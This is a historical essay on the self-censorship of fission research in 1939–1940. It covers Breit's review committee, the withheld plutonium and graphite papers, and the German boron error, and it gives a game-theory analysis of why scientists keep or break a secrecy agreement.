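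But Turner had not seen the full importance of his idea, which neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of. Making plutonium does not require separating isotopes, and according to Weart, Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

Szilard immediately replied to Turner that his own reactor paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. This was an exaggeration, since Briggs had made a request only about Szilard's own work, but it persuaded Turner to ask the *Physical Review* for a delay.

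Szilard's method worked only on people he could reach, such as Anderson, who was down the corridor, and Turner, who happened to write to him. Szilard also asked Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, to try to set up a committee to regulate publication on fission. Before Urey had got far, a paper appeared that Szilard had not known about.

### Element 93 in print

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published "Radioactive Element 93", a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and shown that uranium-239, which has a half-life of 23 minutes, decayed into a substance with a half-life of 2.3 days. This was a new element, now called neptunium.

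This was the first and most essential step in the process that Turner had just agreed to keep quiet about. The next step was easy to guess, because an element 93 nucleus that emits an electron becomes element 94. Bohr and Wheeler's theory, published in September, also gave a careful reader some reason to expect that element 94 would split as readily as uranium-235.

McMillan and Abelson had not broken any promise. They were studying elements heavier than uranium, and in Weart's view they did not see that this had anything to do with chain reactions. Szilard's approach could not catch such a paper, because an author who doesn't know that a result is sensitive has no reason to ask anyone about it. The only way to catch it was to have someone check it at the journal.

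Scientists interested in fission, some of them from Britain, protested. They could not undo the publication, but Weart believes the protests helped settle the argument about secrecy in the United States.

### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to check papers at the journals. He had known Szilard and Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He had also just joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a place in the physical sciences division of its National Research Council. At a division meeting, he proposed that American scientists control publication on fission.

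*Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975) records Breit's memories of the meeting, given in a telephone interview. Some of those present were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. The meeting nevertheless set up a committee on publications, and Breit became chairman of its uranium subcommittee. He described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. Breit remembered Frank Jewett, the president of the Academy, as chairman of the main committee, but Smyth and the Academy's own history both name Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician. Breit also recalled that Eisenhart had chaired the meeting, so he probably confused the two men after 35 years.

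Smyth dates Breit's proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart has him finding his solution around the beginning of June. Most likely he made the proposal in April and wrote to the editors in June, when, according to the National Academy of Sciences, the committee was formally organized. Either way, the plan was already under way when the element 93 letter appeared, so the protests made it easier for Breit to win people over but did not give him the idea.

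Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative and asked them to submit papers on fission for review before printing them. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of the subcommittee (Urey, Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia). They sent back their opinions, and Breit told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee cleared papers it considered harmless. The rest stayed out of print, and only a limited number of people working on the subject received copies. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, as a book or in another form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

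Participation was voluntary, and Breit had no power to punish editors who refused. But the editors agreed, and Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. The main committee covered every field that might matter for defence, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating with it.

Weart describes the procedure as the work of physicists, with no government participation. It is true that no official ordered it, but Briggs ran a government bureau and the government's uranium committee. When Roosevelt reorganised that committee in June 1940, its members included Breit, Beams, Pegram and Urey as well as Briggs. Five of the six people who judged papers on fission therefore also advised the government on which fission research to support. Unlike the editor of a general physics journal, they were well placed to recognise a sensitive result.

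Szilard was not among the six. Breit told Weart that there was some prejudice against Szilard, so he left him off the list of people he consulted. Breit trusted Fermi, Wigner and Urey without any official clearance, but had great trouble over Hans Bethe, because someone in a high position feared that Bethe was unreliable. Szilard had also just lost his place as a government adviser. On 15 June, the date of the issue with the element 93 letter, he attended a meeting of a new advisory group in Washington, where Briggs announced that he would dissolve the group when the meeting ended. Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government spent a large sum on the advice of foreigners and recent citizens and the chain reaction then failed. Szilard did correspond with Breit and Tate about the censorship, according to the catalogue entry for the American Physical Society's *Physical Review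 records, 1940-1947*.

The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that the Academy and the Research Council had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

### What happened to the papers

The number of papers Breit's subcommittee handled is hard to determine, because it cleared some of them and dealt with several journals. The best available figure is for the *Physical Review* alone. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list Tate drew up in March 1946 of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that were voluntarily withheld during the war. The total was probably not much larger, since Smyth writes that most physicists soon went into war work and the committee almost stopped receiving papers.

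Two of the 18 were letters on the discovery of plutonium. In January 1941 McMillan, Glenn Seaborg, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl reported that they had bombarded uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and had probably made element 94. In March Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy confirmed it. McMillan had published his letter on element 93 without hesitation only seven months before the January letter, which he and his colleagues withheld.

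Breit had not said when the papers would appear or who would release them, so in 1946 Tate had to work this out himself. He wrote to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, who saw no point in further delay but worried about what he called "spy scare hysteria". Condon referred him to Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's research. Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and that neither the author nor the editor had any legal duty to consult anyone, though it would be prudent to ask the army. By then Tate thought it was probably too late to stop the letters, and many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue.

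Breit's promise about credit was kept for the plutonium papers. The journal added a footnote, quoted by the science writer Philip Ball, with the original date and an explanation that the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the work. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

Szilard had less luck publishing his reactor paper. In 1946 he sent Tate a shortened version with new notes, but the editors would print only the original text. In August he wrote that the army had asked him not to publish for the time being and had mentioned objections from the Patent Office. The editors of his reminiscences call the delay indefinite.

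### Why it worked in 1940

Breit's procedure had a good deal in common with the plan that Szilard and Weisskopf had cabled to Paris in March 1939. Under both, journals would preserve the date of a discovery and selected colleagues could read it in private. The differences lay mostly in who had to cooperate and who made the decisions:

| | 1939 scheme | Breit's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Refugee physicists, by cable and letter | A member of the National Academy of Sciences, through its research council |
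| Who had to agree | Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark | Editors of American journals |
| Who started the process | The author | The editor |
| Who judged the danger | Not specified | Six named scientists |
| Who could read a withheld paper | All the cooperating laboratories | A limited number of people working on the subject |
| What the author received | A date of receipt | The original date, an acknowledgement and a promise of publication |

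Breit's arrangement required far fewer people to agree than the 1939 scheme, which failed when one laboratory in Paris refused. It was made among American editors, so no foreign laboratory could veto it. An American physicist who disliked secrecy had little chance of avoiding it, because nearly all the important papers went through Tate's office. However, Breit could keep only American results out of print. Soviet physicists had made no agreement with anyone and were free to publish.

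But better organisation would not have been enough in 1939, because the editors would probably have turned Breit down. Weart attributes the change mainly to the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Weart notes that German troops were then chasing what was left of the French army. The United States would not enter the war for another year and a half, so Lawrence was describing how physicists felt.

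The war had also removed the strongest practical objection to secrecy, Wigner's point that American physicists would suffer if they held back alone. With the Paris group silent too, an American who kept quiet ran much less risk of seeing someone else publish the same result in *Nature*. Weart does not make this point, but the lower risk must have made it easier for ambitious physicists to withhold their work out of patriotism.

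By the spring of 1940, new results had also made the danger more definite for physicists who had thought it silly to keep a remote possibility secret. Fermi, who had once estimated the chance of a chain reaction at one in ten, had found that graphite absorbed very few neutrons, and experiments had confirmed Bohr's idea about uranium-235.

Few of the physicists came to like secrecy, however. Weart writes that they censored themselves against their own inclinations, and that even Szilard and Teller later argued strongly for open publication.

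## Whether the withheld results slowed Germany and the Soviet Union

The best argument for the secrecy of 1940 is based on Fermi's measurement of graphite. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. German physicists concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen that rarely absorbs neutrons. They never obtained enough heavy water.

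According to Ord, physicists in Britain also misjudged graphite, but the Americans later told them about the error. Nobody told the Germans, so a single number from Columbia might have led them back to graphite, which the first American reactor used.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports, recalculated the results with modern data, and concluded that Germany had good reason to give up on the graphite it could get.

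### What Bothe measured

In January 1941, Walther Bothe, an experimental physicist in Heidelberg, and his colleague Peter Jensen tested graphite from the Berlin firm Siemens Plania. Bothe thought it was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. He and Jensen built a sphere of it 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the centre and lowered the sphere into a tank of water.

Bothe and Jensen wanted to know the diffusion length, a measure of how far a thermal neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it. The water around the graphite sphere slowed neutrons that left it, and some of these drifted back in. To measure these returning neutrons, Bothe and Jensen counted thermal neutrons at 6 and 50 centimetres from the centre, then wrapped the sphere in cadmium to block thermal neutrons from the water and counted again. The cadmium reduced the count 1.36 times as much at 50 centimetres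 as at 6, because the graphite had absorbed some of the returning neutrons on their way in. This gave a diffusion length of 36 centimetres. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the Uranium Club, had assumed a lower absorption, which would have given a diffusion length of 61 centimetres and a ratio of only about 1.11.

A standard formula turns the diffusion length *L* into an absorption cross-section:

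absorption cross-section = 1 ÷ (3 × *N*² × scattering cross-section × *L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms in a cubic centimetre, and the scattering cross-section measures how readily a nucleus deflects a neutron without absorbing it. Physicists give cross-sections in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or millibarns (thousandths of a barn). Bothe obtained 9.2 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, while Heisenberg had predicted 3 for pure carbon.

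Bothe and Jensen checked whether impurities explained the gap. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a small disk and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. The disk absorbed about 7%, but they calculated that it should have absorbed about 25% if impurities explained the whole gap. They therefore attributed only 1.7 millibarns to impurities and the other 7.5, give or take 1, to the carbon itself.

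Karl-Heinz Höcker, another theorist in the Uranium Club, had calculated in April 1940 that a reactor of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's cross-section reached 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's value for carbon was just below that limit, but its error margin extended well past it, and the actual graphite's cross-section was above it. Bothe concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator without uranium enriched in uranium-235.

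### Boron

The modern value for carbon in an experiment like this is 3.15 millibarns, less than half Bothe's figure. A small part of the error came from the scattering cross-section. Bothe took it to be 4 barns, rounding a 1935 Columbia measurement that Fermi also relied on, but it is about 4.9 barns. Correcting this lowers the figure for the Siemens graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns.

Most of the error came from boron, which absorbs thermal neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon. Wilhelm Hanle, whose talk on a uranium burner had helped start the first Uranium Club, examined the Siemens graphite after Bothe's experiment. He reported in April 1941 that it contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms, and by March 1942 he had narrowed this to about 7. That much boron adds a little over 4 millibarns to the graphite's absorption cross section, compared with 3.15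 from the carbon itself. With a trace of cadmium, the total is 7.7, the same as Bothe's corrected measurement.

Bothe missed the boron because, when graphite burns, the boron inside it turns into oxides that evaporate instead of staying in the ash. He had sensibly reasoned that anything that survived a furnace at 2,400°C would not boil away in a fire at 700°C. Another laboratory had analysed a sample of industrial graphite for him in 1940 and found no boron. Scientists did not fully understand how boron enters and leaves graphite until the 1950s.

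The Columbia group encountered the same puzzle that month. Fermi measured the ash of graphite from the Speer Carbon Company and found less than half the absorption that its boron content implied. Szilard suggested the boron had escaped as vapour. Herbert MacPherson, the industrial physicist who had measured the boron, thought such a loss would be small and not worth investigating.

After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe. He told an interviewer in 1967 that nitrogen in the air between the graphite blocks had absorbed neutrons. Park and colleagues show that this cannot be right, because as little as 1% air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns.

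### Fermi's lucky number

Fermi's value of 3.0 millibarns, unlike Bothe's, was very close to the modern one for pure carbon, but only because two errors happened to offset each other. The commercial graphite that Fermi and Anderson tested, about four tons most likely from the United States Graphite Company, was less pure and had an actual absorption cross-section of about 5.2 millibarns. They had not allowed for the boron in it. Their method also tended to underestimate absorption, because the cadmium they used to screen out thermal neutrons stopped some faster ones as well.

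Fermi's group repeated the measurement in Chicago in 1942 and got 4.9. The values, in millibarns, compare as follows:

| Material and measurement | Value at the time | With modern data |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon, Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.15 |
| Carbon, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.15 |
| Carbon, Fermi's group, 1942 | 4.9 | 3.15 |
| Siemens graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| United States Graphite Company, 1942 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
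| Speer graphite, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon's purified graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Fermi's low figure probably helped keep the Americans interested in graphite. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records their conclusion in June 1940 that uranium distributed through graphite was probably the easiest way to get a chain reaction. They were less sure after the trouble with boron. In February 1941 Szilard wrote in a request for funds that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising.

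American graphite became pure enough for a reactor mainly because its raw material improved. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, and the purest coke comes from petroleum. Two physicists visited the manufacturer Speer in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and learned that coke from the nearby Kendall oil company contained unusually little boron. They persuaded Speer to leave out the other materials it packed around the coke, which halved the output but made the graphite purer. In May 1942 a test pile built with this graphite reached a multiplication factor *k* of 0.995. National Carbon, a much larger firm, then produced graphite for the first reactor under the highest wartime priority. It ran its furnaces hotter and for longer, and had the workers' clothes washed in soap without boron. Park and colleagues estimate that finding the right coke contributed about twice as much to the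 improvement as purifying the graphite.

Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but imports stopped in January 1940 and the firm increasingly had to use coke made from coal. Hotter furnaces could remove most other impurities but not boron. Flushing the graphite with chlorine gas does remove boron, but that method dates from 1947. Coke of all kinds was also scarce in Germany because the steel industry needed it.

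In 2020 Reed described Bothe's result as an experimental error that pushed Germany towards heavy water. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), which Reed wrote with Popp and de Klerk, calls the same measurement absolutely correct. That goes too far, since Bothe's value for pure carbon was more than double the true one. But his practical advice about the Siemens graphite seems sound. In 1980 a former student of his calculated that a reactor made from it would have had to be so much larger than the first American one that it would have been impractical.

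However, in 1947 Erich Höhne, a former factory director at Siemens Plania, wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this would probably have been possible if the authorities had taken enough interest. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne was thinking of purification by heat, which would have left the boron in place. They may be right, but they are guessing what he meant, and Höhne knew the factory.

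### If Fermi had published

If the *Physical Review* had printed the value of 3.0 millibarns in the summer of 1940, German physicists would have seen that a measurement by the world's leading neutron experimenter matched Heisenberg's prediction.

Even with Fermi's figure, the Germans would not necessarily have started building a graphite reactor. Heisenberg had used the same value, 3 millibarns, as an estimate in December 1939, when he thought carbon would work. By the end of February 1940 he had found an error in his calculation and decided that pure carbon with that value would not be good enough, though arranging the uranium in layers might help. Höcker then calculated that layers would multiply neutrons, but only about a tenth as well with carbon as with heavy water. Carbon would therefore have been the second choice, although large amounts of it were much easier to get.

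The figure would have mattered most to Bothe. In June 1940, after a rough first experiment, he was still hopeful about carbon and recommended immediately building a test reactor with it. When a better experiment gave 7.5 the following January, the only contrary evidence he had was a theoretical prediction, and he trusted his measurement. A published measurement of 3.0 would have given him a strong reason to suspect the graphite.

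If Fermi's measurement of carbon's neutron absorption had been published, Bothe might have found the boron in his graphite sooner. But Hanle found it within three months anyway, and the army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The reviewers accepted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had reported, but they still rejected it because they believed that nobody could in practice make it purer than the Siemens graphite. By then German scientists had largely worked out for themselves what they would have learned from Fermi's measurement.

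But a German reader might also have concluded that industry could make graphite pure enough, because Fermi had used graphite that an American company sold by the ton. This would have been partly a mistake, since Fermi's errors had made the material look much better than it was, but it might have led the Germans to look for a better source. They already had one on a small scale. Hanle's colleague Georg Joos had reported in March 1940 that carbon made from sugar contained less than one boron atom per million, and had proposed having a few kilograms made for testing. The first American reactor used about 350 tons of graphite, and it is hard to imagine wartime Germany making that much from sugar.

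The value of 3 millibarns did reach print in Germany. In 1942 Kurt Diebner, who ran the army's side of the work, published a table of neutron data that listed it for carbon and credited it to Bothe. The entry was a mistake, which Bothe later attributed to a typographic error. It seems to have had no effect, but it appeared too late to be much of a test, in a year when the army was already handing the project over to a civilian body.

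### When Germany chose heavy water

The effect publication could have had also depends on when the Germans gave up on graphite, and historians disagree about the date. Popp and colleagues write that the army decided on heavy water in May 1940. If so, Fermi's value would have come too late, because he and Anderson had only just obtained it and a paper could hardly have reached Germany before the summer. But in the same passage they say the army based its decision on Bothe and Jensen's experiment, which took place eight months later. Bothe was also still recommending carbon on 5 June 1940, which would be odd if the army had already decided and told him.

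Park and colleagues put more weight on the army's review of 28 February 1942, which formally ruled carbon out. The dates are easier to reconcile if the decision came in stages. Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and captured the only plant in the world that produced heavy water in quantity, so the army could take its output without paying. A heavy-water reactor would also be more compact, which suited the navy's interest in submarines. The army may well have leaned towards heavy water from that spring, become surer after Bothe's experiment and made the choice official in 1942. There would then have been about a year and a half in which Fermi's value could have influenced the decision, but the army would have had other reasons to prefer heavy water.

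The choice of heavy water still hindered the German project. Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water and did not reach a self-sustaining reaction. The first American heavy-water reactor needed about 6,300 kilograms.

Withholding Szilard's reactor paper may have been more useful than withholding Fermi's number. His lattice of separate uranium lumps works better than flat layers, and it works in heavy water as well as graphite, so German physicists could have used it without solving the problem of boron in graphite. Ord notes that they used layers in most of their experiments, which undoubtedly slowed them down. Heisenberg's group changed to a lattice only for its last experiment, and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Diebner's smaller team had tried cubes of uranium earlier and got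 good results, so German physicists could find the idea without Szilard's paper. But an article explaining the advantage in 1940 might have saved the main group years of work on layers.

### What Germany did with element 93

The letter on element 93 is a better test than any of the withheld papers, because the *Physical Review* printed it and German physicists could react to it. Ord writes that the countries that stood to gain most from the leak appear not to have noticed it. That fits the Soviet Union but not Germany, since by Ord's own account German scientists understood by July 1940, only weeks after the letter appeared, that a reactor could produce material for a bomb.

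According to Popp and colleagues, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, first thought of using element 93 itself as an explosive. He learned from the half-life in the American letter that element 93 decays far too quickly for a weapon. Its longer-lived product, element 94 (plutonium), was the better candidate.

Hardly any work on element 94 followed. The German army's review of February 1942 drew on about 140 secret reports. Its introduction and conclusion praised element 94 as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters described no work on it. Popp and colleagues call element 94 an opportunity that the Germans recognised but did not seize.

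German chemists may have done more than some accounts suggest. Ord, drawing on Kant, writes that the Germans isolated element 93 before May 1941, published the result in 1942, and looked for element 94, plutonium, without finding it. Their neutron source was too weak to make enough. The Americans made their first samples with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. In 1939, 14 cyclotrons were operating around the world, but Germany had none of any size. Without one, Otto Hahn could produce only trillionths of a gram of plutonium, which decays too slowly for such a small amount to be practical to detect by its radioactivity. German forces captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker helped block plans to move the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany. Wolfgang Gentner, a Heidelberg physicist who helped complete the Paris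 cyclotron, kept the Uranium Club from using it.

Weart thinks Turner's withheld paper on uranium-238 could have been an essential clue for the Germans, but it now looks less valuable because Weizsäcker had reached much the same idea within two months of Turner. The later American results on plutonium might have been more useful to them. By the end of May 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had shown by measurement that plutonium splits more readily than uranium-235, whereas Weizsäcker had only an inference that nobody in Germany could check. An army that wanted proof before spending money might have paid attention to a published measurement.

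### Why Germany built no bomb

Whether further clues would have helped the Germans depends on what was holding them back. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, and they compare its resources with what the American Manhattan Project needed. Separating uranium-235 was beyond Germany's means, since the American plants for it cost about $1.2 billion and at their peak used nearly 1% of American electricity. Plutonium would have been cheaper, as the American plutonium works cost roughly half what Germany spent on its V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a large, well-organised effort in mid-1940.

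Germany spent around 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, against 2 billion on the V-2. Popp and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of any document like the one in which Frisch and Peierls told British officials how a bomb would work and roughly what it would take. Heisenberg devoted half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear explosive, and he described something closer to a reactor running out of control. No one in the Uranium Club worked out the physics of a bomb that used fast neutrons.

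The timing was also bad for the German project. Karl Becker, a chemist by training who headed army ordnance, killed himself in April 1940 after being blamed for an ammunition shortage, and his successor had no background in science. When Weizsäcker wrote about element 94 that July, Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need a new weapon. By December 1941 the war in Russia was going badly, and the army would support only research that promised results in the foreseeable future.

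The historian Mark Walker, who has studied the captured German reports since the 1980s, gives the scientists more credit for effort. As Popp and colleagues quote him, he agrees that the Nazi state never attempted the huge industrial project a bomb required. But he thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, and he lets readers decide whether that counts as trying to build a bomb.

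How much American secrecy slowed Germany depends partly on whether Walker or Popp and colleagues are right about the German scientists. If, as Walker argues, they were making all the progress they could, they would have used a published result, and withholding it would have slowed them somewhat. If, as Popp and colleagues argue, they left their best opportunity almost untouched for a year and a half, they would probably have left another American paper unused too. The evidence is mixed. The search for element 94 in Berlin supports Walker, while the absence of any serious work on how a bomb would explode supports Popp and colleagues. On either view, the decision not to spend heavily on a bomb did more to stop Germany than any missing measurement did.

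### What Soviet physicists read, and what they noticed was missing

Soviet scientists had a different problem with graphite. Weart writes that they did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator. Ord adds that they correctly worked out how well graphite slows neutrons without absorbing them, and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. But they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put a reactor out of reach.

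This publication also bears on Weart's claim about Germany. Ord fairly points out in a footnote that if the Germans took no notice of good graphite data in a leading American journal in 1940, they might have ignored Fermi's data as well. But the Germans did read the *Physical Review* that summer, since they noticed the letter on element 93, and they would have looked harder at a paper by Fermi.

Soviet physicists, in contrast, missed the letter on element 93 and its implications for nearly three years. They learned about plutonium through espionage in 1943 and only then went back to the letter for details. In March of that year, spies also reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium. This made the physicists reconsider the even mixture, and they thought of the lattice almost at once. They could have learned the same thing from Szilard's paper in 1940 had it been published.

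Soviet physicists would not have had long to use it by then. Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Soviet government gave nuclear research a much lower priority. When work resumed in earnest in 1943, the programme had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needs around 50 tonnes. Ord reports estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The higher figure rests mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in 1943 rather than 1945. These estimates roughly indicate how much American secrecy might have delayed the Soviet Union without espionage. However, the army imposed most of that secrecy, and did so after Szilard and Breit had arranged theirs.

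The halt in publication was also a clue that fission research had become secret. Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. By the usual account, he was serving in the air force near Voronezh in early 1942 when he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to argue that the Soviet Union must build one too.

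Ord tells a brief version of this without Flerov's name and dates it to 1940. That seems too early, because Breit's censorship began only in June of that year and foreign readers would have needed time to notice the missing papers. Ord also doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this signal. They could perhaps have kept publishing harmless papers under the same names, but most of those physicists had moved to war work and had little time to write any.

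Flerov's inference was correct, but Stalin's government already had better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant who spied for Moscow, had sent it a summary of the British report on the feasibility of a bomb. By early 1942 several agents had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one. Flerov's letter added at most a respected scientific opinion to the spies' reports.

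It is less clear whether anyone in Germany drew the same conclusion. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein found almost nothing published on the question. He warned that the lack of a German bomb does not show that officials were unaware of the Manhattan Project, since they may have received reports and not believed them. Popp and coauthors think German physicists may well have suspected that their former colleagues were working in secret.

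The British applied Flerov's method to Germany and got the opposite answer. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by members of the Uranium Club. Peierls went through those from the first few years and concluded that Germany had no crash programme occupying most of its physicists. In March 1944 Oppenheimer studied a German paper that appeared to show how far behind its authors were, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance. The Allies were not certain enough of either finding to slow down.

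### Grace's and Ord's verdicts

Katja Grace concluded in 2015, according to MIRI's summary, that Szilard's efforts caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results, encouraged further secrecy, and probably slowed the German project "in expectation". The phrase means on average across the ways events might have gone, as seen at the time. His efforts may have made little difference in the actual war, because Germany ended up far behind the United States for several unrelated reasons.

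Grace's distinction is useful here. In the spring of 1940 Szilard could not have known that German graphite contained too much boron, that the army would lose interest or that Weizsäcker's idea would produce no results. Any of these might have turned out differently, and then a withheld result could have mattered a great deal. Withholding the results also did little harm to the American programme, since the people working on fission could still read them.

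Ord credits Szilard with stopping Fermi's paper and thinks this probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water from Norway, where the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. But he wrote this in 2022, before Park and colleagues published their analysis, and assumed that the Germans had measured graphite badly. If their graphite really was unusable, the boron in it did more than the secrecy to make them depend on heavy water. Ord also thinks that Turner's paper would have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs if it had been published. This is more convincing for the Soviet Union than for Germany, though Soviet physicists had overlooked the letter on element 93 and might have overlooked Turner's paper too.

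His overall judgement is about everything the atomic scientists did to influence events, including the secrecy, the letter to Roosevelt and the later attempts to prevent an arms race. He thinks they saw the main issues early and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall.

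## Whether a few researchers can hold back a result when one group will not

The Paris group broke no promise by publishing, because it never agreed to withhold anything and Joliot-Curie told Szilard plainly that he would go ahead. Some accounts obscure this, including that of Badash and colleagues, who write that his team disregarded Szilard's plea for censorship when it submitted a paper. If they mean the March paper, the team had by then received only Szilard's tentative February letter, which contained no request.

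Members of an agreement can shame or expel a colleague who breaks it, and that threat may deter people from doing so. They have no such power over a group that never joined. They can persuade it, offer it something, or keep withholding their own results without it. Szilard tried persuasion, and he also wanted Columbia to continue withholding its results even if Paris published, because he believed Paris would eventually give in.

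### Credit against secrecy

Suppose two laboratories have the same result, and each must decide whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. If both publish, they share the credit and the result is no longer secret. If only one publishes, it gets all the credit, and the other's silence achieves nothing because the result is public anyway. If both withhold, neither gets any credit yet, but the result stays secret.

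The choice then depends on whether a group cares more about getting credit or keeping the secret. The table uses illustrative values of 4 for whichever matters more to the group and 2 for the other.

| What the group values more | Its choice | Payoff if the other withholds | Payoff if the other publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Withhold | 2 | −4 |
| Credit | Publish | 4 | 0 |
| The secret | Withhold | 4 | −4 |
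| The secret | Publish | 2 | 0 |

A group that values credit more does better by publishing, whatever the other group does. If both groups are like this, both publish and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of silence from the other group does not help, because publishing would still be the better choice.

A group that values the secret more wants to match the other group's choice to withhold or publish. This is an assurance game, in which the group's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to withhold. If the other group withholds with probability *q*, withholding is worth 4*q* − 4(1 − *q*) on average and publishing is worth 2*q*, so withholding is better if *q* is above two-thirds. Reliable news about the other group can therefore be enough to change the outcome.

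Ord describes something closer to the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. Physicists did care about being first that spring. According to Badash and colleagues, members of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had a policy of writing and wiring Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, to ask him to print their papers within about two weeks.

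But Joliot-Curie behaved more like a player in an assurance game. He accepted the principle of an agreement, asked that it cover every laboratory likely to take up the question, and stopped publishing in September 1939, when laboratories in Britain and Germany did too. This evidence is not conclusive, because he may just have been polite in his letter. The war also made secrecy more valuable to France and made others' silence more likely, so it could have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

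Pegram's choices also fit the assurance game. He gave up on secrecy in April 1939, when he did not know how many laboratories had joined. In 1940, when the French were no longer publishing, he asked Fermi to withhold the graphite measurement.

Fermi's behavior fits neither game. He wanted to publish in March 1939, before he had heard of the Paris note, and still wanted to in 1940, when laboratories in the countries at war had stopped publishing. So he was not waiting for assurance that others would hold back. Nor does he seem to have simply wanted the credit, since he offered to abide by a majority vote and gave way when Pegram asked him to. He thought the danger was remote and that publishing was a duty, but he was willing to let his colleagues overrule him.

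Pegram and Joliot-Curie made the decisions that ended the attempt, so the assurance game seems to describe April 1939 better. This reading makes Weart's claim that Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success" more plausible. They already had promises from laboratories in several countries, but neither Pegram nor the French knew about most of these promises. A fuller list might have changed some minds, but it would also have shown the French how many people had to keep their word.

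### The arithmetic of numbers

If each group independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two groups, 66% for four, and only 35% for ten. For ten groups to be as likely as four to all stay silent, each of the ten would need about a 96% chance of doing so.

In the assurance game above, a group should withhold only if the chance that everyone else stays silent is more than two-thirds. That chance is 73% with three other groups, so the group should withhold, but just under 66% with four, so it should publish. Adding one group can therefore lead them all to publish, even though none has become less reliable.

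Protecting priority strengthens the case for withholding. Suppose a recorded date of receipt reduces a scooped group's loss from 4 to 1. The group should then withhold if the chance that all the others stay silent is above one-third. Nine others who are each 90% likely to stay silent have a 39% chance of all doing so, which is high enough. Szilard and Weisskopf were right to include this protection in their telegram, even if it did not cover everything the French wanted.

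Real laboratories do not decide independently. If they all respond to the same event, such as the outbreak of a war, they tend to fall silent or publish together, so the chance that all of them stay silent is higher than multiplying their separate chances gives. If they always made the same choice, it would be 90% for any number of groups. But an agreement also has to hold for more than one result. If four groups each have a 90% chance of staying silent about each of two discoveries, and every decision is independent, the chance that they keep both secret is 43%.

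### The unilateralist's curse

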